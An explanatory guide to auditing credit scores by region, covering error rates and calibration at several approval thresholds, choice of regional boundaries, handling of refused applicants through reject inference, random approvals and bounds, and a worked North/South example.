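# Checking Credit Scores by Region: Error Rates and Calibration at Different Approval Thresholds

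## What the check measures and why it is done by region

Lenders check a credit score by region to find out whether using the same score and approval threshold everywhere leads to more mistakes, or different kinds of mistakes, in some regions than in others. A score that looks accurate nationally can still lead a lender to reject too many good borrowers in one state, or to underestimate how many borrowers in another will fall behind. National averages hide both problems because a region with a small share of the borrowers barely affects the average. The analyst therefore groups borrowers by region and compares how often the lender decided wrongly in each one and whether predicted default rates matched the actual rates.

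### How a score becomes a decision

A credit score is a number that represents how likely a person is to repay. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically, based on key attributes of the applicant and aspects of the transaction". To build such a system, a developer takes the credit records of many past borrowers as of a given date, looks up whether each borrower repaid over the following period (often two years), and fits a statistical model that predicts repayment from the records. The model then estimates each new applicant's probability of repaying, which the developer usually rescales to a number such as 680.

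The results depend on what counts as default, which is commonly defined as a payment 90 days or more late within those two years. A Federal Reserve report to Congress on credit scoring similarly classed accounts as seriously bad if they were 90 days or more delinquent, or involved in a repossession or a charge-off (the lender writing the debt off as a loss). Someone who falls 60 days behind and then catches up counts as a good borrower under the 90-day definition but a defaulter under a 60-day one, so the definition partly determines which borrowers the score can misclassify.

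The lender picks a threshold and approves applicants who score at or above it. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) describes this in two steps. First, the model turns an applicant's features X into a probability, p(X) = Pr(Y = 1 | X), where Y is 1 for a borrower who repays and 0 for one who defaults. Then the lender approves the applicant if p(X) is above the threshold and refuses otherwise. Either step can go wrong in a region, so the check uses calibration to test the probability and error rates to test the decision.

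### The four rates

A borrower either repays or defaults, and the lender either approves or refuses, which makes four possible results. Mirpourian, Fu and Kelly, in *Check Your Bias!*, a guide for lenders from the organisation Women's World Banking, set them out in a two-by-two table. Here is such a table for an invented region with 1,000 applicants:

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
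| Approved | 720 (true positives) | 80 (false positives) |
| Refused | 80 (false negatives) | 120 (true negatives) |
| Total | 800 | 200 |

Each rate is a count divided by the total of its column:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of borrowers who would repay that the threshold approves: 720 of 800, or 90%.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of those same borrowers that it refuses: 80 of 800, or 10%.
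- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of borrowers who would default that it approves: 80 of 200, or 40%.
- The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of would-be defaulters that it refuses: 120 of 200, or 60%.

The TPR and FNR add up to 100%, and so do the FPR and TNR, so one rate from each column is enough.

A second region also has 800 good borrowers and 200 bad ones. At the same threshold, the lender approves 680 of the good borrowers and 40 of the bad ones. It makes 160 mistakes, as it did in the first region, so its accuracy is 84% in both. But the FNR is 15% instead of 10%, and the FPR is 20% instead of 40%. A good borrower in the second region is 1.5 times as likely to be turned away as one in the first. This five-point difference in FNR is a regional gap, and an analyst who compared only overall accuracy would miss it.

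A false negative mainly hurts the applicant, who would have repaid but now goes without the loan or pays more for one elsewhere. The lender loses some interest and usually never finds out. A false positive costs the lender money and leaves the borrower with a debt they cannot pay and a damaged credit record. Hurlin and colleagues think the total cost of such a default is likely to be much larger than what the applicant would have lost by being turned down. A high FPR therefore does not benefit a region, even though it means more approvals.

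Filling in the table requires knowing whether the refused applicants would have repaid. No lender knows this, so in practice the bottom row is an estimate.

Throughout, a positive is a borrower who repays, and "predicted positive" means approved. Both *Check Your Bias!* and Hurlin and colleagues use this convention. Many risk teams instead treat default as the positive, since default is what they are trying to detect. For the same lending decisions in the first region above, such a team would report a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 40%, because the two labels swap. Anyone reading someone else's check needs to know which convention it uses before interpreting the figures.

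### Calibration

A credit score is calibrated when the default rate it predicts matches the actual rate among people with that score. If a score of 680 means a 5% chance of default, about 5 of every 100 borrowers with that score should default in both Ohio and Mississippi.

Lenders already run a similar check on their borrowers as a whole. Regulation B is the US rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), suggests that a lender can confirm that a scoring system still works by finding the delinquency rate for each score interval. A regional check repeats that exercise within each region.

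Poor calibration can lead a lender to overcharge borrowers whose risk it overestimates. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lending platform. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, and the researchers attributed the difference to a model that overestimated women's risk. The platform withheld its risk score, so they tested a model they trained on the same inputs, which makes the evidence on calibration slightly indirect. They compared borrowers by sex and race, but the same method works for regions.

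Calibration and error rates don't always agree, so a check needs to test both. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit bureau records to census data and ran both kinds of test. At the same score, Black people and people from low-income families fell behind more often than others, so the score understated their risk. Yet among people with the same future repayment behaviour, those groups had lower scores. An analyst who ran only one test would have found a bias in one direction and missed the bias in the other.

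The score in that study was VantageScore 4.0, a product of the three big US credit bureaus, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time*. Its formula is private, but both tests need only the scores, the outcomes and some way of sorting people into groups. The researchers could therefore work without the formula, and so can a lender that buys its scores from a vendor.

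### Why region

Most lenders run into trouble when they sort people into groups. The FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a chapter of the bank regulator's examination manual, lists the grounds on which US law forbids credit discrimination: race or colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. People who share one of these characteristics form a protected group.

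Under discrimination law, a lender can wrong a protected group in two main ways. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. One example in the CFPB commentary is a lender that relaxes its credit standards for a nonminority applicant but not for a minority applicant in a similar position. Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that does not mention the group. A threshold of 680 for everybody could have a disparate impact if it excluded a much larger share of one group than of others and the lender had no good reason for using it.

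The reason matters a great deal. As Coots and colleagues describe the courts' approach, the person suing must first point to a specific policy that produces a statistically significant disparity. The lender must then show that it needs the policy for a legitimate aim, and creditworthiness is the only aim that courts have accepted as sufficient. Even then the policy can fail if a less discriminatory one would serve as well, according to *Fair Housing Act—Disparate-Impact Claims*, a summary of the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on housing. (Since July 2026 Regulation B has covered neutral rules only when they work as deliberate proxies for a protected characteristic.)

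To test for either kind of harm directly, a lender would need to know which group each applicant belongs to, but for most credit other than mortgages it may not ask. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* states that a creditor "shall not inquire" about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with some exceptions. Lenders must collect some of this information for home loans, and a rule from the CFPB (2026) sets 1 January 2028 as the compliance date for collecting data on small-business lending. A lender may also ask as part of a formal self-test if it tells applicants that they need not answer. But credit card issuers and car lenders typically have no record of their customers' race.

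Almost any lender can split its results by region because it already has applicants' addresses, whereas the platform that Coots and colleagues audited had to infer race from surnames and locations. It is harder to determine how much one can learn about a protected group from a regional result.

Region would be worth testing even if race were on file, because repayment differs a lot by place. Bakker and colleagues found that by age 30, 51% of people from Appalachia and the South had a delinquency of 90 days or more on their credit report, compared with 31% of people from the upper Midwest. This suggests that place is linked to something important to repayment. A credit report doesn't record a nearby factory closing, for example, so two people with identical reports may have quite different odds of keeping up their payments. The figures don't show that any score is wrong, since a score might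 predict the difference perfectly. They also group people by hometown, whereas a lender sees only where someone lives now.

### A check with its rules set in advance

A regional check is most useful as a fixed step in validating a model (confirming that it performs as it should). Before anyone sees a result, the lender writes down the regions, the thresholds, the tolerance (the largest gap it will accept without acting) and what it will do if a gap exceeds the tolerance.

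A regional check fits easily into what banks already do. Hurlin and colleagues place fairness tests in the same round of validation as tests of calibration and stability over time. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, describes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes. If a model is persistently outside the bank's "established performance thresholds" (limits on error, not approval thresholds), the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild it. The guidance is not enforceable and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. On the same day, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, withdrew that agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. Lenders therefore largely decide the details of a regional check themselves.

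That freedom is a good reason to fix the details early. Mirpourian and colleagues describe the usual sequence as choosing a fairness measure, testing for a difference, and then deciding whether the difference is big enough to act on. That decision is less reliable if the team makes it after seeing the results. In the invented regions above, the gap in FNR was five points. A team that had already set a tolerance of three points would have to respond. Without a tolerance set in advance, the team could, even in good faith, decide that six points is reasonable, merge the second region with a neighbour to shrink the gap, or report another threshold where the results look better.

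Passing this check means that the gaps between these regions, at these thresholds, stayed within a limit the lender chose. The system can still be unfair. Suppose half the creditworthy borrowers in every region are women, and at a given threshold the lender refuses 20% of these women and 10% of the creditworthy men. Every region then has an FNR of 15%, so the regional gap is zero even though the lender refuses creditworthy women at twice the rate of creditworthy men. The check also does not cover loan amounts, interest rates or collateral, where Mirpourian and colleagues say unfairness can arise.

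### Region as a test and region as an input

Using region to test a credit score is different from using it to calculate one. The myFICO page *What's not in my FICO® Scores* lists "where you live" among the things that FICO scores, the best-known in the US, do not consider. An analyst can still attach a region to each borrower after the scores are calculated and compare results without changing anyone's score. Hurlin and colleagues assume the same separation for protected characteristics, with the bank leaving them out of its model and the analyst using them only to compare results. When the researchers included gender in a scoring model as a trial, their tests rejected the hypothesis that the model was fair.

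A model that uses region as an input could give lower scores to everyone in places where defaults are more common, including people with spotless credit records. This is also legally risky, because where people live often correlates with their race. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender may not discriminate because of the race of other residents in the neighbourhood of a property offered as collateral.

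Leaving region out of the score does not prevent a regional gap, since other inputs, such as length of credit history, can vary by region. Trying to fix a gap can also easily bring region into the lending decision. If a lender responds to a high FNR in one region by lowering the threshold there, the score stays the same, but an applicant's address now affects whether they get the loan.

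## Choosing the regions, the outcome and the thresholds, and handling refused applicants

The two invented regions compared earlier had fixed borders, one threshold and a known outcome for every applicant. A real lender has to draw the borders, pick the thresholds, decide what counts as repaying, and estimate whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Any of these choices can move a regional gap by several points, so the lender should include them all in a plan written before it sees any results.

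### Which regions to compare

The simplest split is between low- and moderate-income (LMI) areas and everywhere else. A US census tract, a neighbourhood that usually has 1,200 to 8,000 residents, is LMI if its median income is below 80% of the median for its metropolitan area, or for the state if it lies outside one. *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022), a Philadelphia Fed working paper, uses this split because it already exists in law. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 encourages banks to serve the historically neglected parts of the communities where they operate, and its regulations define LMI tracts. The split gives two large groups, and the lender can't be accused of choosing the boundary to suit itself. But it groups a poor district of Chicago with a poor valley in Kentucky, and opposite problems in the two could cancel out.

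Counties suit a lender that wants to know why a gap exists. Their borders rarely change, and the government publishes unemployment and income figures for each one, so an analyst who finds a high FNR in a county can look up economic conditions there. But county populations range from nearly ten million in Los Angeles County to fewer than a hundred in Loving County, Texas, and most lenders will have too few borrowers in the small ones to calculate a meaningful rate.

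Postcodes are convenient because every application already has one, and a lender can use them to find a problem in a single part of a city. But the US Postal Service draws ZIP codes to deliver mail, so one code can cover both a rich suburb and a poor one. There are also tens of thousands of ZIP codes, and grouping them by their first three digits gives roughly 900 larger areas but loses the local detail.

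Comparing urban with rural areas makes sense if the lender suspects a particular cause, such as shorter credit files in rural areas. The result will depend on which definition of "rural" the lender uses. The Census Bureau used to count a town of 3,000 people as urban. Since the 2020 census it has required 5,000 people or 2,000 homes, so many such towns have been reclassified as rural.

For a first check, a lender could reasonably make its main comparison between LMI tracts and other tracts, since both groups will be large, and use counties or states to look for local problems. It should sort people by their address on the day they applied. Someone who defaults may later move somewhere cheaper, and sorting by current address would then shift defaults into poorer areas. The lender should also use each tract's LMI status on the application date, since that status can change when the designations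 are updated each year.

### Why the lender must fix the boundaries first

Suppose four towns each have 200 borrowers who would repay. The lender refuses 10 of them in each of the two western towns and 50 in each of the two eastern towns. An analyst who compares west with east finds an FNR of 5% in the west and 25% in the east. Another analyst compares north with south, each of which has one western and one eastern town, and finds that the lender refused 60 of 400 in both, an FNR of 15%. Both analysts use the same borrowers, scores and threshold, but only the first finds a regional difference.

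Statistics for areas change when someone redraws the areas, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. In *Fairness by "Where"*, Xie, He and colleagues (2022) divided one map of right and wrong predictions in different ways, and the model looked fair on one grid and unfair on another. A partition that seems reasonable can also miss a problem entirely. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) gives an example with 52 people, 24 of whom receive a positive decision, in which a single partition misses a local cluster where the classifier behaves differently.

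A dishonest developer could go further and shape the model to suit the boundaries. He, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sailing in the Location-Based Fairness-Bias Sphere*, trained models that identified crops from satellite images of California. They made accuracy even across the cells of some grids and deliberately uneven across those of another, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. The models did not use coordinates as an input, so leaving location out of a model does not prevent this. The manipulation became harder as more grids had to look fair. With several such grids, the manipulated model was sometimes less biased on the target grid than the ordinary one.

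These experiments used crops, and I know of no reason to think that anyone has done the same to a credit score.

 Choosing boundaries after seeing the results takes far less skill, though, and an analyst can do it without meaning to.

To avoid relying on one partition, Xie and colleagues scored a crop model on 24 grids and looked at the whole spread of results. Training the model to be fair on a single grid of four strips reduced total unevenness across the 24 grids by only about 2%, while training it on randomly drawn grids reduced it by about 21%. A lender can similarly run its check on two or three partitions and report the results for all of them. Random grids would be less useful to a lender, because a gap between two arbitrary rectangles is hard to explain or act on.

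Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, propose a six-step protocol for auditing decisions about people in places. It requires the regulator to declare how much regional variation is legitimate before anyone examines the outcomes, because a later choice "could be tuned to produce any desired verdict". They also warn against copying a tolerance from another population. In their simulated cities, a copied tolerance flagged up to 21% of fair systems, when it should have flagged 5%.

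The plan should state the source and year of the regional boundaries, the minimum number of borrowers per region, and the rule for merging regions with fewer.

### What counts as repaying, and when

Meursault and colleagues used the common 90-day, two-year definition of default and counted anyone who met it on at least one account. They excluded anyone who was already that far behind at the start because they wanted to predict new defaults. This is a good model for a regional check, but a lender might make a few of these choices differently.

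The outcome can cover all of a borrower's accounts or only the lender's own loan. A lender always has records for its own loans, and those are the loans it makes or loses money on. Bureau records on all accounts also cover people who borrowed elsewhere, which makes them useful for handling refused applicants. The two outcomes can give different gaps between regions if, for example, people in one region tend to keep up their car payments but miss credit card payments.

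The analyst also has to choose how long to track borrowers for defaults. A twelve-month window gives results a year sooner than a two-year window, and *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) used twelve months for 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. But defaults may come sooner in some regions than in others. If 10% of borrowers in each of two regions default within two years, but most do so early in one region and late in the other, the default rates after twelve months might be 8% and 4%. The analyst would then report a difference that disappears a year later. Every borrower in the check also needs to have been tracked for the full window. Otherwise, a region where the lender has only recently expanded will look safer than it is, because its borrowers have had less time to default.

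The borrowers should also come from a later period than those the developer used to build the score, because a model nearly always does better on its training data. Meursault and colleagues trained their first model on people from 2000 and 2001 and tested it on people from 2004 and 2005. They needed the gap because the two-year outcomes of the last training group were not known until the end of 2003.

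A single test period may be unusual. The accuracy of both models dipped around the 2008 financial crisis, and a hurricane or factory closure could lower accuracy in one region in any year. Repeating the check on a second period helps to distinguish a lasting gap from a temporary local disruption.

The analyst should count how many people drop out of the data in each region. Meursault and colleagues kept only people with eight consecutive quarters of later payment records. This is sensible, but people with patchy credit files may be more common in some regions than in others. If one region loses 15% of its borrowers this way and another loses 3%, the comparison no longer covers the same kinds of people in both.

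### Which thresholds to test

The live cut-off is the first threshold to test because it decides who gets a loan today. The lender must first decide whether to test the score or its actual decisions, which often depend on other things too. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) uses data from Lending Club, a US online lender, where the lowest score that got funding in 2014 was 662, yet about a third of declined applications had scores at or above that. Those applications would count as approved in a test of the score but as refused in a test of the decisions. Both tests are worth doing, but a gap between regions that appears only in the decisions points to the lender's other rules rather than the score.

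Cut-offs between price tiers matter because a good borrower on the wrong side of one gets a loan but pays too much for it. At these cut-offs, a "positive" decision means an offer at the better price. They are also easier to test than the approval cut-off because, among the applicants it approved, the lender sees outcomes on both sides. The results need some caution because a higher interest rate can itself cause a borrower to default.

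The lender should also test cut-offs it might plausibly adopt on either side of the live one. A simple profit calculation can suggest how far to go. If a repaid loan earns one unit and a default costs λ units, lending breaks even when the probability of repayment, p, satisfies p = λ(1 − p), or p = λ/(1 + λ). Meursault and colleagues put λ at about 3 for a subprime credit card portfolio and as high as 6 for a typical prime one, which gives break-even probabilities of 75% and 86%. A lender that thinks its λ could move from 4 to 5 would test the scores that correspond to repayment probabilities of 80% and 83%.

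Raising the threshold is easier to study than lowering it. If the lender raises it from 680 to 700, it can count how many of its known good borrowers in each region would have been refused. If it lowers the threshold to 660, it needs to know whether people with scores from 660 to 679 would have repaid, but it has never lent to them. Three to five thresholds are usually enough, since each extra one adds another chance of finding a gap between regions that is only noise.

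### The outcomes nobody sees

Lenders learn whether a person repays only if they lend to that person. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also occurs in courts, where, as *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) points out, judges find out whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if they grant release. In credit, most outcomes can be missing. Lending Club funded about 12% of the 1.8 million applications that Bücker analysed, so there were no repayment outcomes for the rest.

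Using only approved borrowers does not solve this problem. They were all approved, so the TPR and FPR at the live cut-off are both 100% in every region.

Take an invented region with 1,000 applicants. The lender approves 600, of whom 570 repay and 30 default, and refuses 400. Let q be the share of the refused who would have repaid. Then

TPR = 570 / (570 + 400q)

FPR = 30 / (30 + 400(1 − q))

| q | TPR | FPR |
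|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 27% |
| 1 | 59% | 100% |

The lender's records are the same in every row. As q rises, the refused group contains more good borrowers, which lowers the TPR. It also contains fewer would-be defaulters, so the 30 defaulters the lender approved make up a larger share of all defaulters, which raises the FPR.

Assuming the same q for every region can hide a gap in TPR. Suppose a second region has the same counts, but q is 0.5 in the first region and 0.8 in the second. An analyst who assumes 0.5 for both will report a TPR of 74% in each and miss a gap of ten percentage points.

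Assuming the same q in both regions can also create a gap. Suppose instead that the lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants in the second region and 665 of them repay. With q at 0.5 in both regions, the TPR is 74% in the first and 82% in the second. If the true q in the second region is 0.78, its TPR is also 74%, and the eight-point gap comes entirely from the assumption.

Lenders can observe approval rates and default rates among approved borrowers, but neither is a real substitute for estimating q. Approval rates need no repayment data, which is why *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) sets them aside as the easy case. But a difference in approval rates may only reflect a difference in how many applicants would repay. Default rates among approved borrowers have a similar flaw, as Coots and colleagues explain. Suppose a lender estimates everyone's risk perfectly and approves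 everyone below 10%. If most approved borrowers in one region have a risk of 2% and most in another have a risk of 8%, the regions' default rates will differ even though the lender has made no mistake and held everyone to the same standard. Lenders have four main ways to deal with the need to estimate q.

### Using repayment on other loans

Many people who are turned down by one lender borrow from another. The first lender can ask a credit bureau for their later records and count those who never fell 90 or more days behind on any account as people who would have repaid. Meursault and colleagues, who had credit files but no applications, relied on this idea throughout. They assumed that people would treat a hypothetical new loan as they treated their existing ones.

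This is probably the best option for most lenders, since it is cheap and uses real behaviour. Its weakness is that the other loan may differ in size and type from the one refused. Someone who kept up payments on a $300 store card might not have managed a $15,000 car loan, and the added debt from the car loan might have caused them to miss payments on both. Some refused applicants will also have no other credit. If they are concentrated in one region, that region's q will be based on the minority who found another lender, who are likely to be safer.

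A low score can also cause some of the defaults it predicts. *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) used a 14-day cut-off that affects whether an additional credit inquiry counts against a person's score. An extra counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. It had no effect on default among people with clean records, but it raised default over two years by 3.2 percentage points among those with earlier black marks. Refused applicants disproportionately have black marks, so their record on other loans may overstate how likely they would have been to default if the lender had approved them.

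### Statistical reject inference

Reject inference means using a model to fill in the missing outcomes. The crudest version labels every refused applicant as a defaulter, which sets q to zero and guarantees a TPR of 100%. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* describes a more careful version, which estimates each refused applicant's probability of repaying from their characteristics and uses that probability to draw a random "repaid" or "defaulted" label. The analyst then combines these labels with the real outcomes of approved borrowers and calculates the rates. Repeating the draw many times and averaging the rates makes the results depend less on chance.

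This works if, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those the lender refused are as likely to repay as those it approved, and if every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), both conditions are needed to get a single answer for fairness and accuracy. Loan officers who act on information outside the file break the first condition. A hard cut-off breaks the second, because there are no approved borrowers below it and the model has to extrapolate.

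Extrapolation can easily become circular. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of loans to small businesses in Malaysia, applied a score built on approved applicants to 264 refused ones and treated the resulting risk ratings as evidence that the refusals were "data-driven rather than arbitrary". But nobody observed whether the refused businesses would have repaid, so this shows only that the score agrees with the decisions. The same mistake would be worse in a regional check. If a score is too harsh on one region, labels taken from it will be too harsh on that region too, and the gap the analyst is looking for will disappear.

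The best evidence on how well these methods work comes from *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024), which used data from a lender that had approved some applicants at random. Reject inference improved the scores only modestly. It improved evaluation more, which is closer to what a regional check needs. The paper's evaluation method gives each refused applicant a prior probability of default, draws labels repeatedly and measures the score on all applicants. The typical error in the estimated AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random good borrower above a random bad one, was 0.123 when refused applicants were ignored and 0.011 with the new method. The paper did not test the method region by region, and a prior that is wrong in only one region would directly bias the estimated gap between regions.

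Some methods try to avoid assuming that refused and approved applicants are alike. They need a shadow variable, which is something that predicts repayment but played no part in the lender's decision once repayment and the other characteristics are taken into account. Bücker re-examined 9,780 applications to a German bank, which he and others had analysed this way in 2013 using the number of months at the current address. That variable had played almost no part in the bank's decisions, but it also had almost no connection with repayment. As a result, the data were compatible with a good applicant's odds of approval being 1.6 times those of a similar bad applicant, or 630,000 times. None of the other 12 characteristics was suitable, and neither was anything he tested in the Lending Club data.

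Bücker argues that a lender with a good score will normally have no valid shadow variable, meaning one that predicts repayment but did not affect the decision to approve or refuse. The lender builds the score from whatever predicts repayment, so anything predictive enough to be useful has normally already affected the decision.

Specialists still disagree about whether reject inference is worth doing. *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that some attribute any benefit to chance while others see moderate gains. Newer methods tend to be more cautious. The method in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (2025) uses outlier detection and confidence levels to choose which refused applicants to label. That may help to train a score, but a regional check cannot skip unusual applicants, because they also count towards the TPR. Rising accuracy can also be misleading. *The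 Illusion of Improvement* (Bücker, Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026) reports that repeated retraining with these methods can raise accuracy while recall, the share of true cases that a model catches, collapses.

### Approving a few people at random

A lender can learn q most directly by lending to some of the applicants who score below the threshold. In the first invented region, it could approve 40 of the 400 refused applicants at random. If 32 repay, it would estimate q at 0.8 and the TPR at 64%. With only 40 loans, the margin of error on q is about 12 points either way, which gives a range of 61% to 68% for the TPR. That is still much narrower than the original range of 59% to 100%.

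Approving a random sample of refused applicants requires no assumption about why the lender refused them, only that chance alone decided who was selected. The lender must therefore draw the sample separately in each region and prevent loan officers from changing who is selected. It can sample more heavily just below the threshold, where loans are safer, if it records the sampling rates and weights the results accordingly. If it samples only from that band, it learns nothing about applicants with lower scores.

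The main cost of approving applicants at random is defaults, which hurt borrowers as well as the lender. In Kozodoi and colleagues' study, a lender making small loans in Spain approved 1,967 applicants at random, and 66% of their loans went bad, compared with 39% for the people it had accepted normally. The random group must have been riskier for some reason besides including people the lender would normally refuse. Even if all 18,047 applicants it had refused would have defaulted, the bad rate for accepted and refused applicants together would have been only 58%. Still, the result shows why few lenders approve applicants at random, and why those that do should keep the loans small.

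### Reporting bounds

A lender that cannot estimate q can report the range of results that different values would produce. With no assumptions about q, the TPR is between 59% and 100% in the first invented region and between 69% and 100% in the second. These bounds are certain to be right, but they overlap too much to show even which region has the higher TPR.

A limit on how unusual the refused applicants are makes the bounds narrower. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, uses a number called Γ (gamma). Among people with the same characteristics, the odds of an outcome for the hidden cases may be at most Γ times higher or lower than for the observed ones. If the observed probability of repaying is p, the hidden probability lies between

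p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp).

When Γ is 1, refused and approved applicants with the same characteristics are equally likely to repay, as standard reject inference assumes. Larger values allow for larger hidden differences between the two groups.

If all refused applicants in the two invented regions are treated as alike, and comparable approved borrowers repay 80% of the time, then with Γ at 2, q can be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.89. The TPR is then between 62% and 68% in the first region and between 71% and 77% in the second. These ranges do not overlap, so the gap is at least three points whatever values q takes in that range. The TPR ranges begin to overlap when Γ reaches about 2.8. The analyst can report that figure and let readers judge whether refused applicants could differ that much from comparable approved borrowers.

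Mansouri's method requires some observed outcomes for every kind of applicant, so below a hard cut-off the 80% is itself a guess. The lender also cannot learn the right Γ from the data, so it should choose Γ in advance, along with everything else. In Bücker's analysis of the German bank's existing customers, nine of the scorecard's coefficients (the weights it gives to facts such as an applicant's occupation) were statistically significant among approved borrowers. When he allowed a good applicant to be up to 1.65 times as likely to be approved as a bad one with the same characteristics, he could be confident of the direction of only one of those nine.

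Bounds also show where more data would help most. Mansouri hid known loan repayment outcomes and then recovered about 16% of them. Choosing these at random removed 16% of the uncertainty about the model's largest errors, while choosing the most informative ones removed a median of 61%. A lender with a limited budget for bureau records could start with the refused applicants whose likely repayment is hardest to estimate, in the regions where they could change the verdict.

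## Calculating error rates by region at each threshold

Once a lender has chosen its regions, outcome and thresholds and decided how to treat refused applicants, it can calculate the error rates in a spreadsheet. For each threshold, the analyst counts the repayers and defaulters in each region who score at or above it, then divides the first count by the region's total number of repayers and the second by its total number of defaulters. Although the arithmetic is simple, an analyst can easily divide by the wrong total.

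Kozodoi and others (2022), cited by Hurlin and colleagues, compared three families of fairness measures and recommended comparing error rates for credit scoring because this allows for differences between groups in the cost of a wrong decision. Lenders have no common format for these checks. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in US finance and found that firms' tests for discrimination vary widely. Anyone judging someone else's check should therefore ask for the raw counts, which are enough to calculate every rate.

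### From a list of scores to a plot

1. Make a table with one row per application, giving the region, the score and the outcome. If higher scores mean more risk, reverse them first.
2. Give each row a weight. An applicant whose outcome the lender observed counts as one person. A refused applicant with an estimated 80% chance of repaying counts as 0.8 of a repayer and 0.2 of a defaulter. If the lender instead approved one in ten refused applicants at random, each of those counts as ten people and the analyst leaves out the other nine.
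3. Sort the rows from the highest score to the lowest.
4. Go down the list, keeping a running total of repayers and another of defaulters for each region. When the list reaches the threshold, these totals are the region's true positives and false positives.
5. Subtract them from the region's total repayers and total defaulters to get the false negatives and true negatives.
6. Divide to get the rates. For region r and threshold t:

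TPR(r, t) = repayers in r who score t or more / all repayers in r

FPR(r, t) = defaulters in r who score t or more / all defaulters in r

7. Plot each rate against the threshold, with one line per region.

Three checks catch most mistakes. The four counts must add up to the region's total at every threshold. When the threshold is set at the lowest score, the lender approves everybody, so the TPR and FPR must both be 100%. Neither rate can rise as the threshold rises, because a higher threshold never approves an applicant whom a lower one rejected.

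### A worked example

This example uses two invented regions, North and South, with 1,000 borrowers each. A score sorts the borrowers into four bands by their predicted chance of repaying. In this simplified example, every borrower's outcome is known.

| Predicted repayment | North: borrowers | North: repaid | South: borrowers | South: repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 475 | 200 | 190 |
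| 0.85 | 300 | 255 | 300 | 255 |
| 0.70 | 150 | 105 | 300 | 210 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 25 | 200 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 860 | 1,000 | 755 |

Suppose the lender approves everyone in the 0.85 band or above. In North, it approves 800 people, of whom 475 + 255 = 730 repay and 70 default. North has 860 repayers in all, so its TPR is 730/860, or 85%. It has 140 defaulters, so its FPR is 70/140, or 50%. In South, the lender approves 500 people, of whom 445 repay and 55 default. The TPR is 445/755, or 59%, and the FPR is 55/245, or 22%.

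Repeating this for the other thresholds gives the full set of results:

| Threshold | Region | TP | FN | FP | TN | TPR | FNR | FPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | North | 475 | 385 | 25 | 115 | 55% | 45% | 18% | 82% |
| 0.95 | South | 190 | 565 | 10 | 235 | 25% | 75% | 4% | 96% |
| 0.85 | North | 730 | 130 | 70 | 70 | 85% | 15% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.85 | South | 445 | 310 | 55 | 190 | 59% | 41% | 22% | 78% |
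| 0.70 | North | 835 | 25 | 115 | 25 | 97% | 3% | 82% | 18% |
| 0.70 | South | 655 | 100 | 145 | 100 | 87% | 13% | 59% | 41% |

At a threshold of 0.50 the lender approves everybody, so the TPR and FPR are 100% in both regions.

At every threshold above that, the lender turns away a larger share of both good and bad borrowers in South than in North. Yet within each band, borrowers in both regions repay at exactly the rate the score predicts. The gaps arise because more of South's borrowers are in the lower bands. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, proves that, under a condition on how the groups' scores are distributed, gaps like these are unavoidable when groups with different repayment rates share a well-calibrated score.

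### How the gap changes with the threshold

| Threshold | TPR gap | FPR gap | South's FNR ÷ North's FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 30 points | 14 points | 1.7 |
| 0.85 | 26 points | 28 points | 2.7 |
| 0.70 | 10 points | 23 points | 4.6 |
| 0.50 | 0 points | 0 points | none refused |

On the plot, these gaps are the vertical distances between the two regions' lines. The analyst finds the live threshold on the horizontal axis and reads each region's TPR above it. At 0.85, the lines are 26 points apart. The FPR lines are easier to read on a second chart with the same axis.

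All the lines start at 100%, where the lender approves everyone, and end at 0%, where it approves no one. The gap between regions therefore shrinks to zero at both ends for any score, so a small gap at a threshold that nearly everyone passes is weak evidence that the score treats regions alike. If this lender's live threshold were 0.85 and it reported results only at 0.70, it would report a gap of 10 points while its applicants faced a gap of 26 points.

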